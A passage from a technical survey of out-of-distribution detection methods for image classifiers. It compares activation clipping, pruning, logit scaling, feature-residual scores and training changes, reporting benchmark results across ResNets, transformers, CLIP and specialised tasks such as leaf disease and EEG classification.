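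Extending this result from activations to logits is harder. The proof assumes that each class's weights have a positive sum. This is impossible when each feature's weights sum to zero across the classes, which weight decay tends to cause. Adding the same constant to every weight satisfies the assumption and leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but it changes the energy score. The support for using ReAct on ordinary networks therefore comes from experiments.

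The spikes seem to come partly from batch normalization, a step that rescales activations using averages and variances from the training data. When Sun and colleagues used statistics from a batch of iNaturalist images instead, the spikes disappeared and the AUROC of the energy score rose from 90.0% to 99.6%. ReAct reached 96.2% without a batch of unknown images. Networks with other kinds of normalization also had spikes, so batch normalization can't be the only cause. The spikes are compatible with the familiarity hypothesis, because an unknown picture can activate fewer features than a familiar one and still activate one or two too strongly.

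In the main experiment, ReAct cut the average share of OOD images accepted as ID from 58.4% to 31.4% across iNaturalist, Textures and the scene datasets SUN and Places. Sun and colleagues chose the 90% clipping level using images of random noise. Clipping at the 65% level raised the share accepted to 74.6%, which is worse than not clipping. At the 90% level, the classifier's accuracy fell from 75.1% to 73.8%. A user can avoid that loss by classifying from the original activations and using the clipped ones only for detection, but this requires running the final layer twice.

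Part of this gain may not reflect better detection of unknown classes. ReAct lowered the share of Places images accepted from 64.9% to 33.9%, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found known classes in 59.5% of the Places images that papers commonly use with ImageNet. A detector that accepted 95% of the images with known classes would accept about 57% of the set, so ReAct was probably rejecting many images that contain a known object.

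### Pruning and rescaling

ReAct needs familiar images to set *c*. ASH, a method that Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, uses only the activations of the picture it is scoring. It sets all but the largest activations to zero, often removing 90% of them, and then treats the survivors in one of three ways:

- ASH-P leaves them unchanged.
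- ASH-B gives them all the same value, chosen so that they add up to the original total.
- ASH-S multiplies them by $e^{s_1/s_2}$, where $s_1$ is the sum of the activations before pruning and $s_2$ the sum after it.

Logit scaling (LTS), from Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024) in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, leaves the activations alone. It multiplies every logit by

$$\left(\frac{\text{sum of all activations}}{\text{sum of the largest 5\%}}\right)^2$$

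and computes energy from the result. Like the factor in ASH-S, this number is large when many features share the activity and small when a few dominate. Multiplying all the logits by one positive number doesn't change which is largest, so accuracy stays the same.

Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, multiply the score itself by a factor. In a convolutional network, each feature is usually the average of a small grid of activations, called a channel. Averaging discards how much the activations vary across the grid and how high they peak. Catalyst computes one statistic $f_i$ for each channel (its mean, standard deviation or maximum), clips it and adds up the results:

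$$S_{\text{Catalyst}}(x) = S(x)\sum_i \min(f_i,\, c)$$

The next table applies each method to the two pictures from the ReAct example. ASH and LTS treat the top two of the four activations as the large ones, and Catalyst uses the mean. The other classes' logits are low enough to ignore, so energy is the largest logit.

| Method | Familiar picture | Unknown picture |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.5 | 3.5 |
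| ReAct | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| ASH-P | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| ASH-B | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| ASH-S | 11.5 | 9.6 |
| LTS | 10.7 | 4.2 |
| Catalyst | 11.9 | 5.3 |

ASH-P makes the unknown picture look more familiar here, and ASH-B has no effect because all the weights are equal. In a real network, their benefit must depend on the weights of the remaining features. Multiplying by a factor also works only when the score is positive, since a larger factor lowers a negative score further.

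The results below are also for a ResNet-50, tested on the four OOD sets from the ReAct experiment. FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted.

| Method | FPR95 | AUROC | Uses familiar images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 58.4% | 86.2% | no |
| ReAct | 31.4% | 93.0% | yes |
| ASH-P | 50.3% | 89.0% | no |
| ASH-B | 22.7% | 95.1% | no |
| ASH-S | 22.8% | 95.1% | no |
| LTS | 19.9% | 95.8% | no |
| Catalyst (mean) | 28.4% | 93.2% | yes |
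| Catalyst (mean) with ReAct | 17.0% | 96.2% | yes |

ASH-P and ASH-S classify pictures identically at the same pruning level, so the large difference in how well they detect out-of-distribution inputs comes from the scaling factor. ASH slightly lowers accuracy if the pruned activations are also used to classify. Catalyst leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged and adds less than 0.01% to the computation.

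Hassan and colleagues argue that Catalyst works because it uses information that averaging destroys. Their ImageNet results don't support this, because the mean, which is just the ordinary feature vector, did slightly better than the standard deviation (29.8%) and the maximum (29.9%). On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, however, the maximum reduced FPR95 to 16.6%, compared with 24.9% for the mean and 35.5% for plain energy. Information from before averaging seems to help on some networks and datasets. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the unknown data, Catalyst was only marginally better than SCALE, the earlier method that rescales activations.

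### Adding a score from the features

Wang and colleagues' detector, ViM (virtual-logit matching), combines energy with a measure of how unusual the feature vector is. It first finds the directions along which the training features vary most. The part of a new feature vector outside those directions is the residual *r*. ViM multiplies its length by a constant α and treats the result as the logit of an extra, unknown class:

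$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha\|r\|}}{e^{\alpha\|r\|}+\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ scales the extra logit so that its average over the training images equals that of the largest ordinary logit. A high score suggests an unknown input. Rearranging the formula shows that ViM ranks inputs by $\alpha\|r\| - \log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is the extra logit plus the energy.

In the two-feature example, suppose cats lie near (3, 1) and trucks near (−3, −1), so the main direction is the line through those points. If training pictures lie 0.5 from the line on average and have an average largest logit of 4, then α = 8. The unknown picture at (0, 4) is 3.8 from the line, so its extra logit is about 30 and its ViM score is almost 1. A cat at the typical distance gets an extra logit of 4 and a score of 0.5.

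With BiT, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet, ViM averaged an AUROC of 90.9% across OpenImage-O, ImageNet-O, Textures and iNaturalist, compared with 86.6% for the best earlier detector. ViM doesn't change the network's classification accuracy, but setting it up requires the features of training images, and scoring a picture takes about as much extra computation as running the final layer again.

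The residual's length contains no information about which class the picture resembles. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is why the residual does worse on iNaturalist, where the differences between classes are subtle. In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) found a similar pattern with CIFAR-100 as the known data. ViM beat energy on Textures, with an AUROC of 86.3% against 79.4%, but lost on CIFAR-10, with 72.0% against 79.2%.

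CORE uses the residual's direction instead of its length, and compares it with what is normal for the predicted class *c*. It removes from the feature vector the part that lies along that class's weights:

$$h_\perp = h - \frac{h\cdot w_c}{\|w_c\|^2}\,w_c$$

CORE then takes the cosine between $h_\perp$ and the average residual direction of the class's training images. It standardizes this cosine and the energy-based familiarity score, using their averages and standard deviations on familiar images, and adds them. In the example, the part along the cat weights is (2, 2) for both pictures, but the residual is (1, −1) for the ordinary cat and (−2, 2) for the unknown object. If (1, −1) is the average residual direction for cats, the cosine is 1 for the cat and −1 for the unknown object.

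The residual has no effect on the predicted class's logit, but it can affect the others, so the paper overstates the case when it calls the residual signal "invisible to logit-based methods". If the network also had a class "dog" with weights (1, −1), the dog logit would be 2 for the cat and −4 for the unknown object. On ViT-B/16, adding the residual score raised AUROC from 79.3% to 84.3%, although that network's logits should already determine its features. The gain came from using the information in the logits better than the energy score does.

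When the two scores are added, a high energy-based score can cancel out a low cosine, so the sum doesn't always flag a picture with one unusual score, although Yang, Kim and Bahk say it does. They also tried a soft version of the minimum, which comes closer to flagging a picture if either score is unusual. It did slightly worse, with an average AUROC of 83.8% against 84.9% for the sum.

CORE takes few resources to run. It needs about 13 training images per ImageNet class to estimate the directions, which take up 8 megabytes, and using the full training set raised AUROC by at most 0.8 points. It doesn't change the classifier's predictions. It has a milder form of ViM's weakness. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the unknown data, it scored 77.4%, below plain energy.

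Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, start by correcting the logits. Some classes have higher logits than others on familiar data as a whole, so TriScore subtracts each class's average $\mu_k$ before computing energy:

$$E(x) = -\log\sum_k e^{z_k-\mu_k}$$

If the ship logit averages 2 and the cat logit averages 0, a logit of 5 counts as 3 for "ship" and 5 for "cat". Gursoy and Mansard combine this score with two others, and don't recommend it as a replacement for ordinary energy. One of the others estimates how far the features would have to move to close the gap between the top logit and the average of the next four, which is LogitGap with *N* = 5. It does this by comparing the gap with how fast it changes as the features change. The other measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the picture is mirrored or cropped. TriScore gives more weight to whichever score is unusually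 high for the picture.

TriScore's main test used adversarial images. On each of four ImageNet networks, it had the highest AUROC of 16 detectors, averaged over ten kinds of attack. Its lead was only 0.5 to 1.7 points, and its AUROCs were between 62% and 72%. Adversarial images still show known classes, so they aren't OOD under the usual label rule. On ordinary OOD images, TriScore averaged 82.7%, no better than the maximum logit's 82.8%. TriScore needs up to 5,000 familiar images for calibration, and each new image takes three runs through the network plus three gradient computations. An attacker who knows how the detector works can also evade it.

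### Changing the training

Cross-entropy training rewards a network for making its logits larger even when their direction stays the same. Logit normalization (LogitNorm) removes this incentive by dividing the logit vector by its length during training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LogitNorm}} = -\log\frac{e^{z_y/(\tau\|z\|)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/(\tau\|z\|)}}$$

Here *y* is the correct class and τ is a temperature hyperparameter. The vectors (2, 1, 0) and (10, 5, 0) now have the same loss, so training can reduce the loss only by changing the logits' direction.

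Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, found that LogitNorm has a side effect they call feature collapse. The network's features varied along only a few directions, which leaves less information for detectors that use or reshape the features. The feature vectors also tended to gather near the origin. They attribute this to the division by ‖*z*‖, which is roughly proportional to the feature vector's distance from the origin. The division explains little by itself, because shrinking the feature vector doesn't change the LogitNorm loss if the constants $b_k$ are zero.

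Their alternative, which appeared at the CVPR conference in 2026, divides the logits by the average distance from the feature vector to the boundaries between the predicted class *c* and each other class:

$$D(h) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\ne c}\frac{|z_c-z_k|}{\|w_c-w_k\|}$$

Extended LogitNorm needs no temperature, probably because doubling all the weights and constants doubles the logits but leaves *D* unchanged, so training can set the scale.

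For the ImageNet-1K test, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for 30 epochs and used MSP as the score. The table gives AUROCs on the OpenOOD test sets.

| Training | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| LogitNorm | 74.6% | 91.5% |
| Extended LogitNorm | 76.9% | 93.2% |

The cross-entropy results match those of the standard pre-trained network, which probably didn't get the extra 30 epochs. Fine-tuning also isn't necessary for gains of this size, since LTS reached 81.4% on near-OOD and 96.5% on far-OOD with a standard ResNet-50.

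On CIFAR-10, most of the improvement came from the original LogitNorm, which raised MSP's near-OOD AUROC from 88.0% to 92.3%. The extension added another 0.6 points. It also made the choice of score almost irrelevant. Six detectors' far-OOD AUROCs ranged from 86.5% to 93.2% on ordinarily trained networks, but only from 96.6% to 96.9% on networks trained with extended LogitNorm. On CIFAR-100, however, MSP's near-OOD AUROC was lower after LogitNorm (78.5%) and extended LogitNorm (79.7%) than after ordinary training (80.3%).

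Both methods need only the usual training data, but they require retraining or fine-tuning the network. After 100 epochs on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 77.3% with cross-entropy, 76.3% with LogitNorm and 76.7% with the extension. After 200 epochs, accuracy with the extension was within 0.1 percentage points of accuracy with cross-entropy.

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced, also changes the training data. It shows the network a collection of outlier pictures and trains it to spread its probability evenly over the known classes for them. A standard way to do this is to add the following penalty for each outlier:

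$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k$$

With five classes, the penalty is lowest, at 1.61, when the probability is split evenly, and rises to 3.69 when one class gets 0.96 and the others get 0.01 each. The penalty depends on the gaps between logits and not on their height, so five logits of 5 have the same penalty as five logits of 0. The method therefore guarantees a low MSP on the training outliers but not a low maximum logit.

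Outlier exposure requires retraining the network with a suitable collection of outliers. How much it helps with new kinds of unknown input depends on how closely they resemble those outliers.

### Which gains carry over to other networks?

Yang, Kim and Bahk tested several of these detectors on five networks. The table gives each detector's AUROC on each network, averaged over eight OOD datasets. The known data is CIFAR-100 for the two networks on the left and ImageNet for the three on the right.

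| Method | ResNet-18 | WideResNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 80.2% | 77.2% | 82.2% | 80.4% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 80.3% | 77.2% | 82.0% | 79.3% | 84.0% |
| ReAct | 80.4% | 75.9% | 86.2% | 81.8% | 86.7% |
| ASH | 80.8% | 77.4% | 83.7% | 36.8% | 53.4% |
| ViM | 80.3% | 78.5% | 82.4% | 77.4% | 89.6% |
| CORE | 82.1% | 80.8% | 86.7% | 84.3% | 90.7% |

CORE improved on energy with all five networks, by 1.8 to 6.7 points, though its inventors ran these tests. ReAct helped on all three ImageNet networks, but less on the transformers than on the ResNet-50, and it did slightly worse than energy on the WideResNet. ViM gained 5.6 points on Swin-B and lost 1.9 on ViT-B/16.

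ASH was close to useless on both transformers. Gursoy and Mansard also found it near chance on ViT-B/16, at 52.4%. ASH suits networks with ReLU, where most activations are zero or small and the large ones matter. Activations in the last layer of a transformer are more evenly spread and can be negative, so removing the lowest 90% discards useful information, and ratios of sums lose their meaning.

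LTS avoids the collapse by setting negative activations to zero before computing its factor, but most of its advantage disappears outside convolutional networks. Over six transformers and MLP-Mixers (a design without convolutions or attention), it lowered energy's average FPR95 from 74.1% to 64.8%, but plain MSP had 65.8%. On the larger ViT-L/16, the AUROC of LTS was 75.3%, more than six points below MSP. The published averages for LTS across architectures are strong, but they include a ResNet-50 and a MobileNet, where its gains were much larger.

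Hassan and colleagues tested Catalyst only on convolutional networks and say that adapting it to transformers would take substantial work. Ding and colleagues tested extended LogitNorm only on ResNets.

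## Which scores do best on the standard benchmarks?

Most of the comparisons so far come from papers that introduce one of the detectors they test. OpenOOD v1.5 is a broader check, because Zhang and colleagues ran about 40 methods on the same networks and test images. (The team isn't entirely neutral. It includes inventors of ReAct, ViM and the nearest-neighbour detector, which measures the distance from a feature vector to those of the training images.)

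The table gives near-OOD and then far-OOD AUROCs for the main post-hoc detectors as of 2023 and early 2024. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) lists the figures for GEN and SCALE. SCALE rescales activations as ASH does but removes none.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
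| MSP | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| Maximum logit | 87.5 / 91.1 | 81.1 / 79.7 | 82.9 / 91.1 | 76.5 / 89.6 |
| Energy | 87.6 / 91.2 | 80.9 / 79.8 | 82.5 / 90.9 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| GEN | 88.2 / 91.4 | 81.3 / 79.7 | 83.7 / 91.4 | 76.9 / 89.8 |
| KL matching | 79.2 / 82.7 | 76.6 / 76.2 | 80.8 / 88.5 | 76.6 / 87.6 |
| OpenMax | 87.6 / 89.6 | 76.4 / 79.5 | 80.3 / 90.2 | 74.8 / 89.3 |
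| ReAct | 87.1 / 90.4 | – / 80.4 | 81.9 / 92.3 | 77.4 / 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 78.2 / 80.6 | 82.4 / 93.9 | 78.2 / 95.7 |
| SCALE | 82.6 / 86.4 | 81.0 / 81.4 | 84.8 / 94.0 | 81.4 / 96.5 |
| ViM | 88.7 / 93.5 | 75.0 / 81.7 | 78.7 / 91.3 | 72.1 / 92.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 81.6 / 93.2 | 71.1 / 90.2 |

(SCALE's 82.6% on CIFAR-10 comes from a rerun in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Yahiaoui and colleagues list 84.8%, which is also their ImageNet-200 figure and looks like a copying slip.)

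MSP, the maximum logit, energy and GEN scored within about a point of each other in six of the eight tests. In the other two, far-OOD on CIFAR-100 and far-OOD on ImageNet-1K, MSP scored lower than the other three by about two and four points respectively. GEN beat MSP in all eight tests. It also matched or beat the maximum logit in every test, but never by as much as a point. KL matching and OpenMax, which compare an output with stored examples for each class, were usually worse than the simpler scores.

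Neither MSP nor the maximum logit is better on every benchmark, and some of the gaps between them are too small to trust. On CIFAR-10 near-OOD, MSP leads by 0.5 points, but the standard deviations over three training runs are 0.25 and 0.47, so the lead could be chance. On ImageNet-200 near-OOD, MSP has almost the same lead, but the standard deviations are only 0.06 and 0.04, so the lead is probably real. On CIFAR-100 near-OOD, the maximum logit leads by 0.8 points, which is also several times the standard deviation.

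Comparing the two scores on each network separately would be a more sensitive test. Every post-hoc detector used the same three networks, and a network on which both scores do badly increases both standard deviations without changing the gap between the scores. On ImageNet-1K there is only one ResNet-50, so we can't tell whether the maximum logit's 0.4-point lead on near-OOD would hold if the network were retrained.

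ASH's results differ between benchmarks by far more than any of this variation. It beats MSP by 10.5 points on ImageNet-1K far-OOD and loses to it by more than 12 points on both CIFAR-10 tests. SCALE, which rescales activations without removing any, recovers about 60% of the gap between ASH and plain energy on CIFAR-10. This suggests that removing activations causes most of that gap and rescaling them causes the rest.

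### No overall winner, and slow progress on near-OOD

No detector in the table leads on all four benchmarks. For near-OOD inputs, nearest neighbours do best on CIFAR-10, GEN on CIFAR-100 and SCALE on the two ImageNet benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to inconsistent testing, since researchers chose different datasets when developing their methods. Methods that retrain the network did well on CIFAR but generally didn't beat post-hoc detectors on ImageNet.

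Near-OOD detection had also improved more slowly than far-OOD detection. On ImageNet-1K, replacing MSP with ASH removes about 70% of the ranking errors on far-OOD images but only 9% on near-OOD images. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because earlier researchers mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD sets. The gap is also partly due to Zhang and colleagues having grouped the ImageNet test sets by difficulty.

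The public leaderboard is incomplete, so papers that rerun the benchmark are a better guide to recent changes. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, from May 2026, compares 12 detectors. Its averages for MSP and ASH on the ResNet-50 match those from 2023, so the new results are comparable. AdaSCALE did best on that network. It chooses a scaling factor for each picture by checking how the activations change when the pixels are altered slightly. It reached 84.4% on near-OOD, about six points above ASH, and 97.3% on far-OOD, where there was little room left to improve.

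CIFAR-100 has seen much less progress. The highest near-OOD average in the same comparison was 81.4%, only 0.3 points above the maximum logit.

### ResNets and transformers

The next table shows how much the ImageNet-1K ranking depends on the network. It adds three detectors that use features:

- **Relative Mahalanobis distance** subtracts a picture's distance from the training data as a whole from its distance to the nearest class.
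- **Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring (BBAS)** records the range of each activation over groups of similar training images. It counts how many activations of a new picture fall outside those ranges, and weights the counts by the class probabilities.
- **The Vendi Novelty Score (VNS)** estimates how much a picture would increase the diversity of each class's feature vectors, again giving more weight to likelier classes.

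| Detector | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0 / 85.2 | 73.5 / 86.0 | 76.8 / 86.3 |
| GEN | 76.9 / 89.8 | 76.3 / 91.4 | 79.0 / 91.0 |
| ASH | 78.2 / 95.7 | 53.2 / 51.6 | 46.5 / 44.6 |
| SCALE | 81.4 / 96.5 | 58.9 / 75.0 | 68.6 / 72.8 |
| AdaSCALE | 84.4 / 97.3 | 74.0 / 88.1 | 72.9 / 89.1 |
| ViM | 72.1 / 92.7 | 77.0 / 92.8 | 75.2 / 93.2 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 77.0 / 86.4 | 80.1 / 92.6 | 78.3 / 92.3 |
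| BBAS | 78.6 / 95.1 | 82.3 / 92.0 | 83.0 / 93.0 |
| VNS | 79.1 / 96.1 | 79.6 / 92.7 | 83.3 / 92.4 |

AdaSCALE and SCALE lead on the ResNet-50 but fall well behind the best detectors on both transformers. ASH again fails on transformers, and on Swin-T it ranks unknown pictures as slightly more familiar than known ones. Removing activations can't be the only cause of these failures, because SCALE removes none and still scores below MSP. The SCALE paper justifies the rescaling by assuming that familiar pictures have a higher average activation than unknown ones, but the Vendi paper points out that this needn't hold for transformers.

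ReAct's weakness on transformers is milder. Zhang and colleagues found that it scored much lower on them than on the ResNet-50, but in the later tests of CORE it still scored slightly better than energy with both kinds of transformer.

GEN is the strongest logit score on all three networks in this table, and the detectors that add features to the class probabilities perform best across them. The inventors of BBAS and VNS ran these tests themselves, but the two methods' similar results make a lucky choice of settings less likely. VNS is also fast. On the ResNet-50, it took 0.78 milliseconds per image, including the network's own computation, compared with 0.59 for GEN, 2.50 for AdaSCALE and 64.66 for a recent version of the relative Mahalanobis detector.

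### Do more accurate classifiers detect better?

The transformers' higher accuracy hardly helped MSP. ViT-B/16 and Swin-T classify 81.1% and 81.6% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76.2% for the ResNet-50, but on near-OOD MSP scored 2.5 points lower with ViT-B/16 and only 0.7 points higher with Swin-T. Work by Vaze and colleagues in 2022 had linked accuracy on known classes to better detection, so Zhang and colleagues had expected the transformers to do better. They suspect that most post-hoc detectors suit convolutional networks better.

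The link between accuracy and detection is clearer when the network's design stays the same. Zhang and colleagues also tested ResNet-50s trained with six recipes for altering the training pictures. With MSP, the least accurate network (74.7% accuracy) had the lowest near-OOD AUROC, 75.8%, and the most accurate (77.6% accuracy) had the highest, 77.5%. The most accurate network was trained with AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each picture. AugMix also raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC from 78.2% to 82.2%. Accuracy can't be the whole reason for ASH's gain, because another recipe, PixMix, reached almost the same accuracy and left ASH at 78.9%.

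Rozumnyi and colleagues compared a wider range of classifiers on 14 OOD datasets, using the best of 21 detectors for each dataset. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, ResNet-50, the least accurate of the eight networks, wrongly accepted an average of 57.1% of OOD images. EVA02-L, the most accurate, wrongly accepted 21.2%, and the other six fell between them, almost in order of accuracy. The more accurate networks were also trained on much more data, so their better detection may come partly from better features rather than from accuracy itself.

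### Unknown classes inside ImageNet

The unknown images in standard benchmarks come from outside ImageNet's validation set, so a detector may benefit from differences in how the two sets of images were collected. Rozumnyi and colleagues avoided this with FI-ImageNet-1k, introduced in September 2026, which consists of mislabelled images from the validation set itself. One of them shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, but ImageNet labels it "electric ray".

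The starting set was 2,597 validation images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any ImageNet class. Two annotators judged each image separately, using a language model's description, a reverse image search, the original label and lists of similar classes. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined and all three had to reach a consensus. The annotators confirmed that 655 images showed an identifiable thing outside the 1,000 classes and found that 962 showed a known class. They left out the remaining 980 as unclear.

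The following AUROCs are for four of the eight networks. DINOv2 learned its features without labels, and Rozumnyi and colleagues trained only a final linear layer on top of them. The score in the last row is the relative Mahalanobis distance, computed after normalising the length of the feature vectors.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | DINOv2-g | EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 71.8% | 75.5% | 75.7% | 74.4% |
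| Maximum logit | 71.8% | 78.6% | 77.3% | 72.0% |
| Energy | 71.5% | 78.3% | 77.0% | 68.9% |
| GEN | 71.4% | 79.2% | 77.5% | 77.9% |
| KL matching | 70.0% | 73.8% | 75.1% | 80.1% |
| ASH-S | 70.4% | 56.0% | 47.6% | 65.4% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 74.2% | 81.1% | 75.4% | 84.2% |

No detector did well. Across all 21 detectors and eight networks, the lowest share of unknown images wrongly accepted was 64.4%. With EVA02-L, the best detector wrongly accepted 65.0%, compared with 16.9% on NINCO. The set has 655 images, so the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, far too small to explain that difference.

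The ranking is partly the same as on the standard benchmarks. Detectors in the Mahalanobis family had the lowest error on six of the eight networks, and ASH again failed on transformers. GEN had the highest AUROC of all 21 detectors on DINOv2-g. But ReAct lowered the energy score's AUROC from 71.5% to 54.5% on the ResNet-50, even though ReAct had previously worked best on that kind of network.

Rozumnyi and colleagues attribute the difficulty to how ImageNet was made. People had already checked these images, so they look like the classes on their labels. The training set may also contribute, since it came from the same process and presumably contains similar mistakes. If a classifier was trained on Denison barbs labelled "electric ray", a detector that accepts another Denison barb is responding correctly to the training data. The image would be OOD by its true label but would still fit the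 training distribution. Searching the training set for these 522 classes would show how often this happens.

In the same study, Rozumnyi and colleagues measured how much contamination had distorted the older test sets by testing EVA02-L on the small samples from which Bitterwolf and colleagues had removed images of known classes. The share of images that the best detector wrongly accepted fell from 22.6% to 12.2% on average over 11 datasets, and from 33.1% to 24.0% on SSB-hard. The lower figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best of 21 detectors on samples of only a few hundred images, but contamination clearly accounts for a good part of the reported errors.

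### CLIP and DINOv2

Zhang and colleagues tested CLIP and DINOv2 on ImageNet-1K with MSP and the maximum logit. CLIP, without any training on ImageNet, was much better than an ordinary ImageNet classifier on far-OOD images, but its near-OOD results were mixed. DINOv2 with a trained final layer was better on both near-OOD and far-OOD images. All three networks had the same basic design and size.

DINOv2 may have an advantage because it trained on more data. The ordinary classifier in that comparison was trained only on ImageNet-1K. In tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, a ViT-B/16 pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21K did about as well on the 14 older datasets as a DINOv2 network with more than ten times as many parameters. On FI-ImageNet-1k, the ViT-B/16's best AUROC was about four points higher.

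FI-ImageNet-1k was even harder for eight models of the CLIP type. With the best of seven ordinary scores for each model, they still accepted 77.8% of the unknown images on average. But these models can compare a picture with any text, so a detector can add names of things outside the known classes. The NegLabel score is the share of the total that goes to the known names:

$$S_{\text{NegLabel}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{\text{known}} e^{z_k}}{\sum_{\text{known}} e^{z_k} + \sum_{\text{added}} e^{z_m}}$$

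Suppose "electric ray" gets a logit of 25 and an added name, "Denison barb", gets 27. If the other logits are negligible, the score is 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12, and the detector flags the picture as out-of-distribution. Without the added name, the score would be about 1.

The choice of names matters a lot. Adding 5,000 general words from WordNet lowered the average share of unknown-class images accepted to 74.6%. Asking a language model for 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class and adding those lowered it to 58.6%. Adding the true names of the unknown classes lowered it to 13.8%. Nobody has that list in practice, but the result shows that the models' image vectors already contain most of the information needed to recognise these images.

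### Leaf diseases and brain recordings

In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to sort photographs of apple leaves into four diseases and a healthy class. Its accuracy, averaged over the classes, was 93.4%. The unknown images were cars and textures, which should be easy to detect, and flowers, which look more like leaves. The table gives AUROCs.

| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
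|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Energy | 51.6% | 77.7% | 40.4% |
| Separate yes/no output for each class | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| Outlier exposure | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |

MSP and energy were no better than guessing on cars, even though cars look nothing like leaves. MSP is also close to useless on flowers, with an AUROC of 41.5% in the table and 58% elsewhere in the paper. Those two figures add up to almost exactly 100%, so one of them may come from a score with its direction reversed.

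The network's features did contain a useful signal, since the distance in feature space to the five nearest training images had an AUROC of 81% on flowers. This classifier has 512 features but only five logits, so much of that signal can lie in the final layer's null space, where it has no effect on the logits.

The last two methods in the table beat plain MSP, but they used 1,600 outlier images in training, so the comparison isn't like for like. The separate yes/no outputs raised the AUROC on flowers by 38 points without any outlier images. These results come from one dataset and apparently one training run per method, but they show that a good result on OpenOOD doesn't guarantee even modest performance on a specialised task.

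In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) found a similar failure with electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They trained a classifier to separate normal from abnormal recordings, then altered the test recordings in 15 ways, for example by swapping electrodes or changing the sampling rate. The average AUROC across these alterations was 52% for MSP and ODIN, 51% for energy and 55% for ASH.

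These altered recordings still belong to the two known classes, so under the definitions used in most work on image benchmarks they are covariate shift, not OOD. The near-chance results therefore don't contradict the OpenOOD results. A two-class task also gives logit scores little information to use. MSP then depends only on the size of the gap between the two logits, so it ranks inputs in the same order at every temperature, and ODIN can differ from it only through its changes to the input. That explains why their AUROCs were within one point of each other in all 15 tests.

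Signal in the Noise (SITN), which Bomatter and Gouk helped invent, was the best detector, with an average AUROC of 90%. It uses a separate model that learns to turn random noise into realistic recordings. SITN runs that model backwards to turn a recording into noise, then checks whether the result looks like the noise used in training.

MSP was still useful on unaltered recordings, where using it to reject the least certain predictions raised accuracy from 80.5% to 83.8%. Rejecting by SITN barely changed accuracy there. When half the recordings had the wrong sampling rate, accuracy fell to 67.5%. Rejecting by MSP raised it only to 69.3%, while rejecting by SITN raised it to 80.7%. Using both raised it to 84.1%, but the system then made predictions for only 43.7% of the recordings.

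## What happens when familiar classes look different?

The altered EEG recordings still belonged to known classes, and most logit scores barely changed in response to them. Image detectors often have the opposite problem of flagging a picture of a known class because its appearance has changed.

### Full-spectrum detection

A full-spectrum test uses the same unknown images as the standard benchmark, but the detector must also accept covariate-shifted images of known classes. For ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues add three sets to the 45,000 ordinary test images:

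- ImageNet-C has photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, including blur and noise, at five levels of severity. The benchmark uses a random 10,000 of them.
- ImageNet-R has 30,000 images of 200 known classes in other styles, such as illustrations and sculptures.
- ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 new photographs, which its makers gathered by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure.

The table gives AUROCs for a ResNet-50, with the standard result before the full-spectrum one.

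| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% → 60.8% | 85.2% → 72.3% |
| MSP, AugMix training | 77.5% → 63.1% | 86.7% → 74.6% |
| SHE | 73.8% → 61.2% | 90.9% → 83.0% |
| MOS | 72.9% → 66.2% | – |

Most detectors lost more than 10 points on near-OOD. These averages still include the ordinary images, so they understate the drop on shifted ones. AUROC is an average over pairs, so the score for the 50,000 shifted images alone can be calculated. If MSP scores 76.0% on the ordinary images and 60.8% overall, it must score about 47% on the shifted ones. MSP therefore rated a shifted picture of a known class as less familiar than a picture of an unknown class slightly more than half the time.

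MOS had the smallest drop. It sorts the classes into groups of related classes and trains the network with an extra "others" option in each group. It treats a picture as familiar if "others" has a low probability in at least one group. This may help because a dog's breed can be unclear in a drawing even when the drawing is clearly of a dog. By the same calculation, MOS scored about 60% on the shifted images, though it did worse than MSP on the standard test.

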